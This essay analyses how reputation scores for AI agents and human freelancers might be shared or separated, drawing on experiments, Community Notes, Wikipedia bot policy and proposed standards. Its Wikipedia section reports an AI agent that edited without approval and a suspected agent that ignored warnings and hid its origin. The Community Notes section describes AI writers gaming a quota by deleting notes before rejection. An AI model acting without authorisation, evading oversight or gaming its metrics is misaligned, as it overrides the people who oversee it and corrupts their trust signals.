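People who use AI can also get less credit for the same result. In Niszczota and Grützner's *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), workers counted small pictures in a grid, some with help from an AI model. A separate group of 491 people in the UK could then spend their own money to destroy part of a worker's £1 bonus, although they gained nothing by it. Every worker they judged had solved all five tasks correctly. On average, they destroyed about 10% of the bonus if the worker had no access to AI and 36% if the worker had used it on every task.

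The best objection to giving agents and people equal credit for the same record is that a score is meant to predict future performance rather than reward past performance, and the same record can predict more failures for an agent than for a person. Software may also have no claim to fair treatment. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) argue in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* that discrimination is a serious problem when it targets groups of people, but not when it targets machines.

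That leaves out the agent's principal, who may be one person with a small business. Clients seem to care that a person is behind the agent when they know it. In an experiment with 1,198 people, *Social Preferences Towards Humans And Machines* found that participants reciprocated more with a machine when they knew that a person would receive its earnings. The principal can fairly ask clients to judge the agent's work by the same questions as a freelancer's, but that doesn't mean the answers must go into the same score.

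### Whether experience overcomes the prejudice

A separate scale would keep reminding clients that they are dealing with software. If clients start out distrustful, the reminder could prevent good agents from getting the jobs they need to prove themselves. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how long this distrust lasts.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that people's reluctance to cooperate with a known bot persisted over repeated play. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same partner, either a person or a learning algorithm called S++. They told about half of the participants the truth about their partner and misled the rest. Whatever they had heard about their partner, people cooperated slightly more with the algorithm (46% of the time) than with other people (41%). But openly identifying the algorithm as a bot lowered cooperation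 by about ten percentage points, which wiped out its advantage. Telling another 190 participants before the game that people do better if they treat the bot like a human made no noticeable difference.

Part of the problem was that S++ adapted to how people treated it. When partners cheated, it lowered the payoff it was aiming for and became less likely to try for mutual cooperation. It lowered this target most when people knew it was a bot. Similarly, if clients treat an agent badly because they have a low opinion of it, and the agent learns from them, it could come to deserve that opinion.

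Jiang and colleagues found that people could overcome their initial reluctance. In their later experiments, some selectors saw an icon showing whether each candidate was a person or a bot.

| Experiment | Part of the game | Chose a person | Chose a bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, identities hidden | All rounds | 45% | 41% |
| Second, identities shown | First two rounds | 53% | 36% |
| Second, identities shown | Second half | 39% | 54% |
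| Third, identities hidden | Second half | 41% | 50% |

In the remaining rounds, selectors kept their points. Those who saw the icons avoided bots at first, even though they didn't expect bots to return less than people. They switched to bots after learning that bots returned more. In the third experiment, which lasted 18 rounds instead of 10, selectors eventually chose bots more often than people even when identities were hidden. But selectors who couldn't tell bots from people also became more likely to keep their points rather than trust anyone.

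The icons hurt the human candidates, who did not try to match the bots' generosity and earned less in the second half of the longer game. A generous person had no way to stand out, because selectors could judge candidates only as "people" or "bots". Individual scores would have given that person a way to compete, whether the marketplace used one scale or two.

Other experiments also have mixed results. In *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, Tan, Li and Wu (2025) found that adults trusted AI and human partners equally at the start of a repeated game, but later invested more with the AI and were quicker to trust it again after a loss. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT made decisions on behalf of real participants. People trusted their partner 62% of the time when ChatGPT made the partner's decisions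 and 74% when the partner made them. In a prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated 49% of the time with ChatGPT and 56% with a person. Previous use of ChatGPT didn't significantly reduce the resulting losses.

One possible explanation is that Tan's and Jiang's participants played repeatedly and could earn more by finding out whom to trust. A track record can correct a mistaken expectation, but it may have less effect on someone who already knows that a machine will cooperate and sees no harm in cheating it. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) suggest that people may expect a machine to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return.

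A separate scale would therefore do the most damage if clients rarely looked at it. If the marketplace shows agents' results to clients who distrust agents, those clients can learn from the results in much the same way as Jiang's selectors did. A shared scale could reduce clients' distrust, but it can't make them feel they owe anything to software.

### When judgment depends on the group

Clients who deal with an agent only once may still treat it well to protect their own reputations. This is called indirect reciprocity, in which people earn a good reputation by helping others who have one.

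Even children are more likely to cooperate with a robot they have seen cooperate with someone else. In *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions* (Neto, Pires and colleagues, 2025), children aged 8 to 10 watched a robot play a game with another child and then played with it themselves. Each player could keep three LEGO bricks or cooperate by risking them. If both cooperated, each ended up with five bricks, but a player who cooperated alone lost all three. Of the 58 children who had seen the robot cooperate, 81% cooperated with it, compared with 36% of the 58 who had seen it refuse. The experiment shows that a robot's conduct affects how children judge it, but it had no human partner for comparison, so it doesn't show that children judge robots and people alike.

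The children's responses also made it worthwhile for the robot to cooperate. The robot can keep three bricks, or risk them by cooperating and get five if the child cooperates too and none otherwise. Cooperating therefore gets the robot more bricks on average when the child's chance of cooperating is above 60%, and here it was 81%. In simulations based on these figures, two of three simple learning algorithms learned to cooperate most of the time.

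Indirect reciprocity also needs a rule for deciding which actions earn a good reputation, and that rule may treat groups differently. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) modeled a population split 90% to 10% between two groups. Members could give up 1 unit of payoff to give someone else 5. They examined 256 rules for judging members, including rules that judged dealings within a group differently from dealings between groups. They measured fairness as the worse-off group's average payoff divided by the better-off group's.

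Rules that ignored group membership produced fair outcomes, but sometimes with little cooperation. Some rules that took it into account led the majority to cooperate only with its own members, while the minority cooperated with nobody. Others supported cooperation that was both widespread and fair. The best rules had three judgments in common, and applied them both within and between groups:

- Helping someone in good standing is good.
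- Refusing to help someone in good standing is bad.
- Refusing to help someone in bad standing is good.

In a mixed network, this would mean that cheating an honest agent damages a client's reputation, just as cheating an honest freelancer would. The network could enforce this with separate scores for people and agents, but it would have to record how people treat agents as well as how agents treat people.

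The larger group had more influence in the model. A majority could keep cooperating despite an uncooperative minority, but if the majority refused to help anyone, the minority couldn't sustain cooperation even among its own members. In a network of people and agents, the habits of whichever group is larger would therefore matter most. Smit and Santos gave both groups the same abilities, so their model doesn't show what happens when one group is less reliable.

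Clients may also judge an agent by what they think of agents in general. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues, 2024) models this by having observers judge one random member of a group and apply the verdict to everyone in it. Such a stereotype is less accurate than an individual reputation, but it can produce more cooperation if people share it more widely, because they then disagree less about who deserves help.

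In Kawakatsu and colleagues' model, how widely people shared reputations mattered more than whether those reputations described individuals or groups. When each group kept its own opinions, members cooperated more with their own group, even though nobody deliberately favored their own side. *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* reported the same favoritism in an earlier model. Under the strict judging rule that Kawakatsu and colleagues studied most closely, stereotyping died out when everyone could see all reputations. It could take over the population when each group kept its information to itself, even where it reduced cooperation.

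These models suggest that limiting who can see ratings is a bigger concern than keeping separate scores. If people see only what other people say about agents, and agents see only what other agents say about people, the two groups can settle into distrusting each other even if neither intended to. Two separate scores would avoid this if everyone could see both.

Judging individuals by their group may do less harm when the group is defined by its members' conduct instead of an outside label. *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models newcomers who sometimes rely on the general standing of everyone who follows the population's usual strategy. When they did so 20% of the time, the number of stable combinations of a judging rule and a cooperative strategy rose from 25 to 44. The model differs greatly from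 a marketplace because only rare newcomers used stereotypes, but it suggests that a client who must generalize would do better to ask how a particular model and set of tools has performed than how "AI" has.

### Who counts as an agent?

Once the group affects the score, operators and freelancers have a reason to be in whichever group is rated higher. In the earlier example, where clients rated people more leniently, an operator could gain 0.6 stars by posing as a freelancer, without improving the agent's work.

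Catching such operators is difficult. Dvorak and colleagues showed 647 raters decisions from their games, and the raters could recognize ChatGPT's decisions only if they also saw written reasons for them. In the first experiment by Jiang and colleagues, choosing the longer reply would have identified a bot in 95% of rounds that included one, but an operator could remove that clue by telling the agent to write short messages.

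Even a fairly good detector would wrongly flag many people as agents. Imagine a network with 10,000 human freelancers and 500 agents posing as freelancers. A detector that catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 5% of the people would flag 450 agents and 500 people. More than half of the accounts moved to the agents' list would then belong to people, who would have to prove that they do their own work. Personhood credentials wouldn't prove this, because they show only that a person holds the account.

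People may also want to pass as agents. By the second half of Jiang's second experiment, a human candidate would have gained by displaying the bot icon. A freelancer could likewise sell their own work as the output of a fast, tireless agent.

In the ERC-8004 registry, an "agent" label may reveal little about who is behind the activity. A researcher posting as OB-David (2026), in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, studied the registry's records on Ethereum from January 29 to June 9, 2026. Ordinary wallet accounts left most of the feedback, agents rarely dealt with other agents, and about 95% of the registered agents had no clients. The ratings may therefore consist largely of people's opinions, recorded under agents' names. These findings don't prove it, because a program can also control an ordinary wallet, and much of what agents do never appears on the blockchain. Anyone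 who used these records to set a separate standard for agents would not know whether it reflected the judgments of agents or of people.

The division is even less clear for people who work through agents. Participants in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment handed 38% of their decisions to ChatGPT when their partners would know, and 41% when their partners wouldn't. If a freelancer on Upwork has an AI tool clean a spreadsheet and then checks every row, the account belongs on neither list. Neither does the account of a company whose agent does most jobs while an employee takes over the difficult ones. A rule based on who did more than half of the work would require the marketplace to measure a division of work it can't see, and an account's classification could change from one job to the next.

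Asking people to declare their use of AI doesn't solve the problem either. In Niszczota and Grützner's experiment, some workers reported their own use, and the judges saw only that report. Workers who said they had used AI on every task lost an average of 32% of their bonus, while those who said they hadn't used it lost 12%. A worker who had used AI on every task could expect to save about 20 pence of the £1 bonus by lying. The judges seem to have suspected this, since they destroyed slightly more of the bonus when a worker claimed not to have used AI than when a record showed that the worker hadn't.

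The best reply to these objections is that separation can be useful without being perfect. Many agents connect openly through software channels, and their operators advertise them as agents because some clients want agents. A network could put these in their own group and leave doubtful accounts where they are. But the openly declared agents would then bear any disadvantage of being in that group, while agents that hid would avoid it.

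People on a network have less reason to hide their use of AI if less depends on whether they disclose it. A freelancer can tick "drafted by AI, checked by me" with little risk if the client treats it as information about that job. But if ticking the box moves the account to a list where the same work earns 0.6 stars less, the freelancer has a strong reason to leave it empty.

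## Which designs share some parts of a rating system and separate others?

A network can share or separate each of the four parts of a rating scale. For example, a marketplace can ask clients the same question about a freelancer's spreadsheet and an agent's, but give the two workers different starting scores. It can also let agents compete with people for work while allowing only people to give ratings. Five designs cover most of the practical combinations.

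| Design | Unit | Rating rules | Starting value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled score | The same for all | The same for all | The same for all | The same for all |
| Two separate scores | One for people, one for agents | Differ by group | Differs by group | Differs by group |
| Shared unit, separate starting values | Chance of completing a job as agreed | The same for all | Depends on how earlier newcomers of that kind performed | The same, unless failures differ in cost |
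| Typed records | One for each kind of work or conduct | The same proof for everyone within a type | One for each type | A minimum for each type that matters to the client |
| Cap per principal | Any | All of a principal's accounts together count up to a limit | Any | Limits on activity apply to the principal's total |

When agents and people share every part of a rating system, honest people suffer because agents can easily get new identities. Fully separate systems leave clients unable to compare bids from agents and people, and they reward operators who pose as freelancers. The other three designs try to avoid both problems, and a network can combine a cap per principal with any of the other designs.

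### A shared unit with separate starting values

If the unit is the chance that a worker completes a job as agreed, a network can estimate it after *n* jobs, *s* of them successful, as

(*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

This is the average of a beta distribution. Prost explains that the beta reputation system, an established method, uses this distribution to model good and bad evidence. The numbers *a* and *b* act like imaginary past successes and failures, so a newcomer's score is *a* / (*a* + *b*). If human newcomers have succeeded 90% of the time and agent newcomers 60%, the network could start people at *a* = 9 and *b* = 1, and agents at *a* = 6 and *b* = 4.

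| Record | Person's estimate | Agent's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jobs | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| 20 successes in 20 jobs | 0.967 | 0.867 | 0.100 |
| 200 successes in 200 jobs | 0.995 | 0.981 | 0.014 |

The gap closes because the number of imaginary jobs stays at ten while the number of real jobs grows. When a person and an agent have the same record over *n* jobs, the gap is 3 / (10 + *n*), however many of those jobs succeeded. A higher starting score also doesn't help a poor worker for long. A person who completes 120 of 200 jobs scores 0.614, while an agent that completes 190 scores 0.933.

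A person starts at 0.90, and an agent needs 30 clean jobs to reach that score. A spreadsheet agent that does fifty jobs a day will finish 30 before evening and have its ratings about a week later. An agent that handles one lease a week would need more than half a year, so the same starting value puts it at a disadvantage for much longer.

The weight of the starting value matters as much as its level. With *a* = 60 and *b* = 40, an agent would still start at 0.60 but need 200 clean jobs, instead of 20, to reach 0.867. That much weight makes sense only if agents are nearly all alike. The network must also keep the figures current, because agents as a group can improve as fast as Metaculus's forecasting bots did.

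A low start also discourages whitewashing. If clients look only at the estimate, an operator gains from a new identity as soon as the old one's estimate falls below the starting value. In the first 20 jobs, that takes three failures for an agent that started at 0.90 and nine for one that started at 0.60. Sporas, an older system that Prost describes, starts every newcomer at the minimum, so a new identity never helps, but honest newcomers start at the bottom too.

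The higher starting score should go to verified members, including agents with a verified principal if new agents of this kind perform as well as other verified newcomers. If the network took members' word that they were human, an operator could gain the equivalent of 30 clean jobs by lying.

### When the evidence is fake or correlated

The formula counts every success as real and as new information. Thirty invented successes raise a new agent's score from 0.60 to 0.90, just as thirty real ones would. The invented ones would cost about 8 cents in total at the median price of a rating on the Base blockchain. A freelancer who does two jobs a week needs fifteen weeks to collect thirty real ones.

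Correlated results are harder to notice because each one is genuine. If an agent's 200 successes have a correlation of 0.1, they count as about 9.6 independent ones, and its estimate should be about 0.80 instead of 0.981. More such successes would never count as more than ten independent ones, so the agent's estimate can't exceed 16/20, or 0.80. The estimate for a person whose results were equally correlated couldn't exceed 0.95, and the gap between the two would never fall below 0.15.

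If each fault lasts only a day, the same 200 jobs, spread over four days, count as about 34, so the agent's estimate is 0.91. The estimate also falls, from 0.981 to 0.867, if an operator replaces the model after 200 clean jobs and the network keeps a tenth of the evidence.

### Community Notes: open to AI writers, judged by people

On X's Community Notes, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed letting AI models write notes as well. All notes would go into one pool, and only people would rate them. The paper argues that people trust a note because of who judged it, regardless of who wrote it. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025, and *Community-Driven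 API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system has worked since.

The unit is the same for every note. X's algorithm predicts each rating as

*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is the overall average, *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency, *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ is the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's, and *i*ₙ is the note's own helpfulness. If "helpful" counts as 1, "not helpful" counts as 0 and *μ* is 0.5, a "helpful" from a lenient rater (+0.2) who shares the note's viewpoint (+0.2) leaves only 0.1 for *i*ₙ. The same rating from a strict rater (−0.2) with the opposite viewpoint (−0.2) leaves 0.9. The algorithm searches for the values that best fit all the ratings together.

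This corrects for raters who approve of everything, which is one source of inflation, but it can't remove a bias that all raters share. Raters see a label on AI-written notes, so a general dislike of AI would lower those notes' scores and be mistaken for poor quality.

People and AI writers enter by different routes. Under the rules that Twitter announced in 2022, new volunteers started with a score of zero and could write notes once they had raised it to five by rating other people's notes well. An AI writer can't do this because it may not rate. Instead, it submits 50 test notes, which software checks:

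- At least 95% must have working links.
- At least 98% must be free of harassment and abuse.
- A model trained on past ratings must find enough of them comparable to notes that X has shown.

Once admitted, an AI writer has a daily quota that depends on its hit rate. The hit rate is the number of its notes that X showed minus the number that raters rejected, all divided by its total number of notes. A hit rate of 5% allows 15 notes a day, 10% allows 50, 15% allows 200, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. A writer with at least eight rejections among its last ten decided notes drops to two a day.

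These limits are stricter than any that people face. Among human notes with enough ratings, X showed 10.4% and raters rejected 9.0%, so the hit rate, which is the difference between the two, was 1.4%. An AI writer with the same hit rate could usually publish only five notes a day. The stricter limits are reasonable because the volunteers' time is scarce and a program could take up nearly all of it, while a person who writes one weak note a week takes up little. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum for X to show a note.

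Many AI writers failed the entry tests or gave up. Of the 65 accounts that began the tests, 32 published notes and 19 were still active in June. The Community Notes team built the most productive writer, which wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, though its notes received only 22% of the ratings. The team is reporting on its own product, but the underlying data is public.

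Outside evaluations disagree about how AI writers compare with people. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that between September 2025 and March 2026, X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. Among notes that received a verdict, the figures were 88.8% and 68.5%. Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) field-tested a single AI writer and found that X showed 13.07% of its notes and 18.02% of people's. The AI submitted its notes later, so they collected fewer ratings. Even when the same pool of raters scores people and AI in the same unit, their scores depend on which posts they choose and how early they write.

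A single hit rate also doesn't show what kind of mistake a writer makes. According to the R Street Institute, when raters rejected a note, they said the post didn't need one in 50.6% of cases for AI notes and 42.4% for human notes. They were less likely to call AI notes argumentative or biased than human notes.

One weakness of the quota, which other networks could easily copy, is that a writer can delete a note before raters reject it. The deleted note still counts in the total, but the writer avoids the extra penalty for a rejection. If X showed 15 of a writer's last 100 notes and raters rejected 10, the hit rate would be 5%. If the writer had deleted those 10 in time, it would be 15%, and the quota could rise from 15 notes a day to 200. Deleting bad notes does save raters' time, so the incentive isn't entirely harmful.

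The other weakness is that the quota applies to accounts, and one operator may run several. An operator whose account drops to two notes a day could open another with a new phone number, pass the tests and start at ten.

A job marketplace would have more trouble banning AI raters. An agent that hires a freelancer may be the only party that knows whether the work was satisfactory, so ignoring its rating would deny the freelancer credit for the job.

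### Wikipedia: permission for each task

Wikipedia has admitted automated editors for much longer, and it relies on permission instead of a score. The May 2024 version of its bot policy requires a bot to have its own account, with a name that makes clear it is automated. The operator applies for approval of each task, and a group of experienced volunteers usually asks for a short supervised trial first. An approved bot gets a flag that hides its edits from the public list of recent changes by default. A completely new task usually needs a new application.

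The rules of conduct are the same for bots and people, but the entry requirements differ. An unregistered visitor can edit an article, while a bot starts with almost no permissions. People applying to run a bot should be editors in good standing with experience of the kind of task they want to automate. Only an administrator can run a bot with administrator powers. A marketplace could similarly bar an agent from jobs that its principal isn't qualified to supervise.

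Wikipedia also counts a bot as one of its operator's alternative accounts and holds the operator responsible for repairing any damage. That makes it harder for operators to escape blame by opening another bot account, provided they identify themselves.

In March 2026, an AI agent called TomWikiAssist edited Wikipedia without approval. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that it wrote several articles at about the pace of a human editor, so rules aimed at fast, high-volume editing would not have caught it. Volunteers who check new articles recognized the writing as AI-generated. The agent then admitted it was an AI, and an editor blocked it. Gizmodo reports that the block was for running unapproved bot scripts.

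The agent later named a person as its operator, but the other editors couldn't tell whether the name was right. An operator's name is useful for enforcement only if someone has verified it. Less than two weeks after the block, editors reported another suspected agent, which had ignored warnings and used home internet connections to disguise its origin. These cases don't show how many agents edit undetected.

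Later that month, Wikipedia's editors tightened their rules on AI-generated text. According to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, editors may still use a language model to suggest improvements to their own writing, as long as they review the result and the model adds no content of its own. The rule applies to every account because it concerns how someone produced the text. Nobody has to decide whether an account belongs to a person or an agent, but someone still has to recognize AI-generated text.

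### Typed records

Wikipedia's approval of individual tasks is a simple form of typed record. Chishti and colleagues would go further and base what an agent must risk on the strength of the evidence. In their example, one agent has ten security audits that only automated scanners had checked, and a rival has thirty that experts reviewed. The first agent would either lose the job or have to put down a larger stake than the rival.

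With typed records, agents and people start as newcomers in each kind of work. An agent with 200 clean jobs spread evenly over ten kinds of work has only 20 in each, so it scores 0.867 in each kind instead of 0.981 overall. A person with the same record scores 0.967 in each kind. The network could reduce this effect by using part of the overall record as the starting value in a new field, but the more of the record it carries over, the easier it becomes to earn trust on simple jobs and exploit that trust on important ones.

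Producing a single score means combining the separate measures again. The average of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.35 is 0.80, so someone who can fake three measures can hide a bad fourth. Taking the lowest value, 0.35, prevents that. In Prost's simulations, ranking accounts by their weakest measure lowered the ranks of networks of fake identities once their attacks grew beyond a small size. But it also made honest accounts' ranks a poorer guide to their quality, since one unlucky measure can give a good worker a low rank. Clients can avoid the problem by checking only the measures that matter for the job.

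#### ARMS: thin records get extra checks

Open-source projects regularly receive code from strangers, some of whom now use AI agents. *ARMS* (Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues, 2025) proposes rating people and agents on the same seven measures of security, such as how quickly a contributor fixes vulnerabilities. It focuses on security because tests can show whether code works but often can't show whether it is safe. The same reasoning suggests that a marketplace needs reputation least where it can check the work directly.

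Under this proposal, ARMS would recommend a smaller first contribution or an extra review, rather than rejection, for newcomers with thin records. It would treat missing information as unknown rather than bad. Contributors with low scores would face stronger safeguards on important projects, such as review by two people. The project's maintainers would still make the decision.

ARMS would track an agent's model family, version, surrounding software and operator separately, and keep the agent's reputation apart from the operator's. But Kalu and colleagues also suggest that the formula lower the scores of accounts with little time in the community, which could work against agents. If an agent's record restarts with every new version, a frequently updated agent may always look new, even when each update improves it.

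The proposal has no test results yet, and one of its examples offers only limited support. In March 2024, a backdoor was discovered in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. The attacker had become a co-maintainer after contributing harmless work. Kalu and colleagues say ARMS would have given the attacker a low score in October 2021, when the account was less than a year old. But by 2024 the account had more than two years of contributions, so its score could have been much higher. The researchers acknowledge that no reputation system works against someone who patiently builds trust in order to abuse it.

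#### AGTP-TRUST: identity apart from conduct

*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), a draft standard for AI agents, reports an agent's identity verification separately from its behavior, because a well-identified agent can behave badly and an anonymous one can behave well. Verified agents are in Tier 1, agents that merely claim to belong to an organization are in Tier 2, and experimental agents are in Tier 3. Each agent also has a behavior score from 0 to 1. In Hood's examples, a Tier 1 agent scores 0.30 and a Tier 2 agent scores 0.85.

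Both numbers matter to a client because the Tier 1 agent's owner is easier to sue, but the Tier 2 agent is less likely to make that necessary. Under the draft, Tier 2 agents may do little more than look up information unless they obtain a further certificate, however good their conduct. Apart from that rule, each client or network sets its own threshold. A mixed network could do the same for freelancers by showing separately whether it has checked their documents and what share of their jobs they completed.

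The draft lets the organization that issues a score include the strength of an agent's identity check as one of several inputs, so identity and conduct aren't entirely separate. In its example, an agent with 0.95 for identity and 0.70 for past behavior gets an overall score of 0.78. A client who took 0.78 as a measure of past behavior would think too well of the agent.

Issuers may also use different secret formulas, as credit bureaus do, so a score of 0.80 from one need not mean the same as 0.80 from another, even though they all use the same format.

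New agents should start between 0.40 and 0.60, so the owner of the agent that scores 0.30 would gain by registering a replacement. One way into Tier 1 is to prove control of an internet domain, and buying another domain is easy. To prevent this, the network would have to tie both agents to the same principal.

Hood also recommends that buyers accept only scores computed in the 30 seconds before a purchase. That stops an agent from presenting an old score, but if clients take a week to leave ratings, even a new score is based on conduct from a week earlier.

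### Limits on each principal

A cap per principal limits the combined effect of one party's accounts on a rating, which weakens both of the earlier attacks. If the cap is one rating per principal, 30 fake successes from one principal raise a new agent's score from 0.60 to 0.64 instead of 0.90. If a rival uses four accounts to leave false complaints about a freelancer with 48 good jobs out of 50, the freelancer's success rate falls to 94.1% instead of 88.9% and stays above a 90% threshold.

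Both calculations assume that the network knows who is behind each account. Prost notes that limits on activity work only if identities cost something, since otherwise an attacker can create a new identity for each rating. Someone could get around the cap with thirty shell companies, just as they could get around a per-account quota with thirty accounts. Flow-based scores can limit a group's influence without identifying its members, but they give different clients different scores.

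A strict cap also slows an honest agent or freelancer with one large client, so a network could let that client's ratings count for slightly more as they accumulate, up to two or three.

It is less clear whether a network should cap how much work one principal can do. R Street Institute warns that a few operators could give Community Notes a consistent slant, and by June 2026 one writer was producing over half of the notes X showed. But 42% of the posts with a shown note had only AI-written notes, so a strict cap would have left many of them with none. Human raters also check each of those notes before the public sees it. Nobody checks ratings that way, so the case for capping ratings is stronger than the case for capping work.

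### How the designs compare

The entries below are for each design used on its own. "Strong" means the design removes most of the problem, "partial" means it helps in some cases, and "weak" means it does little or makes the problem worse.

| Design | Whitewashing | Sybil attacks | Inflation | Scores that aren't comparable | Unfairness to honest newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled score | Weak: a start high enough to be fair to people rewards agents that restart | Weak: fake accounts can move anyone's score | Weak: the average hides any extra leniency toward people | Weak: equal scores can come from different tasks | Weak: verified people bear dues that only agents' cheap identities make necessary |
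| Two separate scores | Partial: agents can start lower, but may return posing as people | Partial: fake agents can't outrank people, but false clients can still rate them | Weak: each group's ratings can drift at their own rate | Weak: clients have no common unit for comparing bids | Partial: verified people avoid agents' dues, but honest agents and wrongly labeled people don't |
| Shared unit, separate starting values | Partial: a low start makes restarting pay only after a very bad record | Weak: thirty fake successes cancel the low start | Partial: a question about the result leaves less room for sympathy | Strong: the same number predicts the same success rate if the starting values are accurate and the jobs similar | Partial: a reliable agent starts low but can catch up by doing good work |
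| Typed records | Partial: restarting loses every record, but an empty record in one field looks normal | Partial: faking one type doesn't help in others, but short records are cheap to fake | Partial: measured types such as lateness resist it, but opinions don't | Strong: clients compare records of the same kind of work | Weak: experienced workers become newcomers again in each field |
| Cap per principal | Partial: a known principal can't shed a record by replacing an agent, but a shell company can | Strong: extra accounts add no influence if the network knows who owns them | Weak: it limits one lenient client but not leniency that all clients share | Weak: it changes how much ratings count, not what they measure | Partial: a new agent can benefit from its principal's record, but a newcomer with one large client builds a record slowly |
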